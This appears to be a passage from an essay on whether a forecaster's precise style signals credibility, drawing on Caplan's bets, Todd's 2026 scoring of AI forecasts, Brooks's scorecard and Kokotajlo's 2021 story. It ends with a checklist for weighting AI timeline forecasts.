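The economist Bryan Caplan had the best record, winning all 23 of his bets. His terms and odds were exact, but he mostly waited for someone else to make a rash claim and then bet against it. The statistician Andrew Gelman compares him to a poker player who waits for a nearly unbeatable hand. Which side Caplan takes is therefore informative, but someone using his method would never predict a large change until it was almost certain.

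Some forecasters were vague but broadly right, which complicates the argument that style shows who is credible. Luu thinks John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* gives a better general picture of the future than most of the futurists' books, although it reads like a horoscope and the one concrete prediction Luu found in it was wrong. This is weak support for vagueness, since vague predictions are easy to agree with afterwards.

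The memos that Gates and his colleagues wrote at Microsoft in the 1990s are harder to dismiss. They predicted that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and would matter more than any operating system. They also described how Microsoft could fail to control it. The memos explained the mechanisms precisely but were vague about dates, so a reader who looked only for a year and a probability would have discarded them.

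Inside knowledge alone wasn't enough to make a forecast accurate. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had similar information and said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant market share. His statement was confident and mostly clear, as a credible forecast should be if style shows credibility.

### Todd's scoring of recent AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

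| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
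| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd made his own forecasts as a member of the expert panel LEAP, and he had higher expectations than most people for the first two tests.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd dates to December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and says the result may take several years to validate.

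If Todd is right, readers who judged forecasters by style would have trusted the wrong group. Superforecasters give exact probabilities and weigh opposing reasons, while company leaders often predict undefined events a round number of months away and have products to sell. The leaders still did better, probably because they could see their own unreleased systems and plans. Luu describes a similar advantage at Google, where many employees thought in 2012 that deep learning obviously deserved a huge investment.

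There are several reasons not to lean too heavily on this result:

- Eighteen months is a short time, and most of the questions depend on the same surprise. Todd explains that progress sped up in 2024 and that forecasters didn't know whether this would last. If it had slowed again, the same leaders might have looked worst.
- Benchmarks and revenue both grew unusually fast. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment and the wider economy by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.
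- Todd chose the questions and has a stake in the answer. In 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. His new results defend that article, though he also reports forecasts of his own that were far off.
- The rule of thumb allows company leaders' deadlines to stretch threefold. Applied to a five-year forecast, it permits ten more years, which is too generous to test anything.

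### Other scorecards

The Forecasting Research Institute's results support Todd about AI but not about superforecasters in general. Across the four AI results in its 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

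A habit of expecting slow change probably explains much of this, since it made superforecasters less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. A reader would have gained less by choosing the best group, and taking the median requires no judgment of anyone's style.

The survey in which Cotra came third gives a different picture from Todd's "almost everyone". Its forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

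| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

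The survey respondents did well on most of the benchmarks, but they greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Their FrontierMath result slightly overstates their accuracy, because some answered after OpenAI's o3 model had jumped to 24% in December 2024. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from earlier respondents.

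Over a year of short-term forecasts, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later, so their accuracy didn't show which timeline to believe.

The choice of questions matters in older data too. A 2023 analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Naam adds that benchmarks favor tasks with clear right answers because a computer has to grade the results, so they make AI look better than it is at messier work.

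Company leaders look less reliable on jobs. In May 2026 Altman said that they had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", according to Hindustan Times' *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*. Admitting an error counts in his favor, but the economist David Autor points out that executives may have changed their tone either because they noticed that the job market hadn't collapsed or because they realized that predicting economic ruin was bad for business. In 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Thubron recalls in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*, and that forecast still has more than three years to run.

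AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the least favorable count. By September 2026 the site had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site has no named author and picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the least careful. It also counts Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, although he wrote only that they "may" do so. Five results chosen this way can't overturn Todd's findings, which also don't come from a random sample of questions.

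### Brooks's yearly scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has one of the most open records of any skeptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, running to 1 January 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his yearly self-assessments. He keeps the original wording, so readers can check his grades against it.

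Brooks dates his predictions in three ways. "By" a year means the event will have happened by then, "no earlier than" a year means it won't happen before then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. For example, he expected a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048.

A "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks's forecast about a doglike robot will be right even if no such robot ever appears. A skeptic who chooses late enough dates can therefore make many correct predictions without knowing when anything will happen. Forecasts with a "by" date are a harder test, and those with both dates are the most informative.

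One of Brooks's published predictions was that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later decided that large language models were that thing and had arrived on time. He was right that something important would happen, and few skeptics had committed to such a date. But language models are themselves a form of deep learning, so a strict grader would say the prediction hasn't come true yet. Publishing a prediction's wording lets outsiders see this kind of ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

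### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

In August 2021, four years before *AI 2027* and more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how he expected AI to develop. He described companies investing heavily in large language models, chatbots becoming part of ordinary life, and developers combining many model calls to do longer tasks. The general picture was very good for its time.

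Some of Kokotajlo's forecast was wrong. He predicted that AI would match expert players at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already playing at a strong human level in 2022. He also expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories much more than they have.

The story gave years but few thresholds, and it gave no probability for most of its events, so nobody can score it precisely. Like the Microsoft memos, it was strongest at describing how developments would fit together.

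People also pay attention to Kokotajlo's 2021 story because many of its predictions came true. If 50 people had written such stories and each had an independent 5% chance of looking prescient by luck, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Kokotajlo probably did better than luck, since he got many connected details right and few people were making such predictions in 2021. But his success is weaker evidence of his credibility than it would be if someone had picked him out in advance.

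### Exact and vague forecasts side by side

| | Largely right so far | Mixed or disputed | Largely wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Caplan's 23 bets | Brooks's dated list; the 2025 survey | Simon's ten-year chess deadline; Cotra's 2050s; superforecasters on AI tests |
| Dated but loosely defined | Kokotajlo's 2021 story | Company leaders on AI's abilities | Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 |
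| Vague | Microsoft's internal memos | Naisbitt's *Megatrends* | Toffler's trends, several of which were about to stop |

Every combination of style and outcome occurs, so neither style guarantees a particular one. The table can't show which style does better on average, because it mostly lists cases that people remember.

Even a larger sample would not show whether exact forecasts are more accurate than vague ones, because vague forecasts cannot be graded. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking people who usually make vague forecasts to answer exact questions too. Tetlock came close in his study by having experts give numbers whether or not they normally did. His result about the experts whom journalists favored suggests that a popular style is a poor guide to skill.

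### When forecasters copy the style

If readers start to trust exact forecasts, more people will make them. In the earlier invented example, 60% of knowledgeable forecasters and 30% of the others make exact forecasts. If the others notice that exact forecasts earn trust and their share rises to 55%, an exact forecast raises the chance that its author is knowledgeable from 20% to only 21%.

Futurists were already copying the outward signs of rigor decades ago. Kurzweil claimed that his law of accelerating returns could be charted with "remarkable precision", but graders differed widely on how accurate his predictions were. Kaku said he had interviewed over 150 scientists and had been careful to state time frames, but Luu scored his predictions as 3% accurate.

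Luu makes the same complaint about some recent long-range analyses of AI, which attach probabilities to arguments that resemble the old futurists'. A probability helps when the forecaster has worked out what it depends on, but one added at the end makes a guess look like a calculation. The complaint is somewhat unfair to Cotra, whose model let critics find the faulty input, but it fits forecasts that give a figure such as "37%" without explaining it.

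Anyone can now copy the style of a careful forecaster by asking a language model for a forecast with comparison classes, opposing considerations and a probability. Some AI systems are also good at forecasting. According to Hindustan Times, one won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and a Forecasting Research Institute analysis in July suggested that AI had caught up with superforecasters. But a poor forecaster can get equally polished prose from the same software, so the prose no longer indicates how much work went into the forecast.

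Copying the style of credible forecasters is not always deceptive. In the data that Karvetski and colleagues studied, training changed how people wrote and also made them more accurate. Someone who looks up comparison classes to seem rigorous may learn something from them.

A dated record is harder to fake than a forecasting style, because nobody can go back and publish a list of predictions in 2018, and forecasters who bet on wrong predictions lose money. But someone could publish twenty different forecasts under different names and later claim only the successful one, so a record is convincing only if it is complete.

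### Questions to ask of an AI timeline

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035 and meets a forecaster who says 60%. The reader can take a weighted average of the two. Giving the forecaster a weight of 10% produces an estimate of 24%, a weight of 30% produces 32%, and equal weights produce 40%. For an unknown but serious forecaster, 10% is a reasonable starting weight. No study has measured how far the answers to these questions should change that weight, so any adjustment is a rough judgment.

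1. **Does the forecast give an event, a date and a probability?** If not, the weight is zero, because the reader has no number to average. The forecaster's reasons may still be worth reading, as Microsoft's memos were.
2. **Is it the event the reader has in mind?** If it isn't, the reader should convert it first or leave it out. A different definition of AGI can move a date by decades, more than any judgment about the forecaster would.
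3. **Is there a complete record of earlier AI forecasts that someone else has graded?** A good record over several dozen fairly independent questions could triple the weight to 30%. A few successes that all came from one fast trend might justify 15%. A good record in geopolitics alone should add less than that.
4. **Can outsiders see what the date depends on, and what would change it?** This might raise the weight by half. It also lets the reader correct one bad assumption without throwing away the whole forecast.
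5. **Does the forecaster know how current AI systems work?** This deserves about as much credit as an open model when the question is technical. It deserves very little when the question is about jobs or politics.
6. **What did the forecaster do after the last miss?** Explaining the mistake and changing the method is a modest point in their favor. Denying the miss, or quietly moving the date, could reasonably halve the weight.
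7. **What does the forecaster gain if people believe the date?** An interest in the answer justifies a small discount, since interested people may also have the best information. If the forecaster is the only judge of success, the reader should give no credit for claimed successes until someone else has checked them.
8. **How confident and precise does it sound?** This should barely change the weight. A range much narrower than other informed people's is a reason to lower it, unless the record or the model explains why this forecaster can be so sure.
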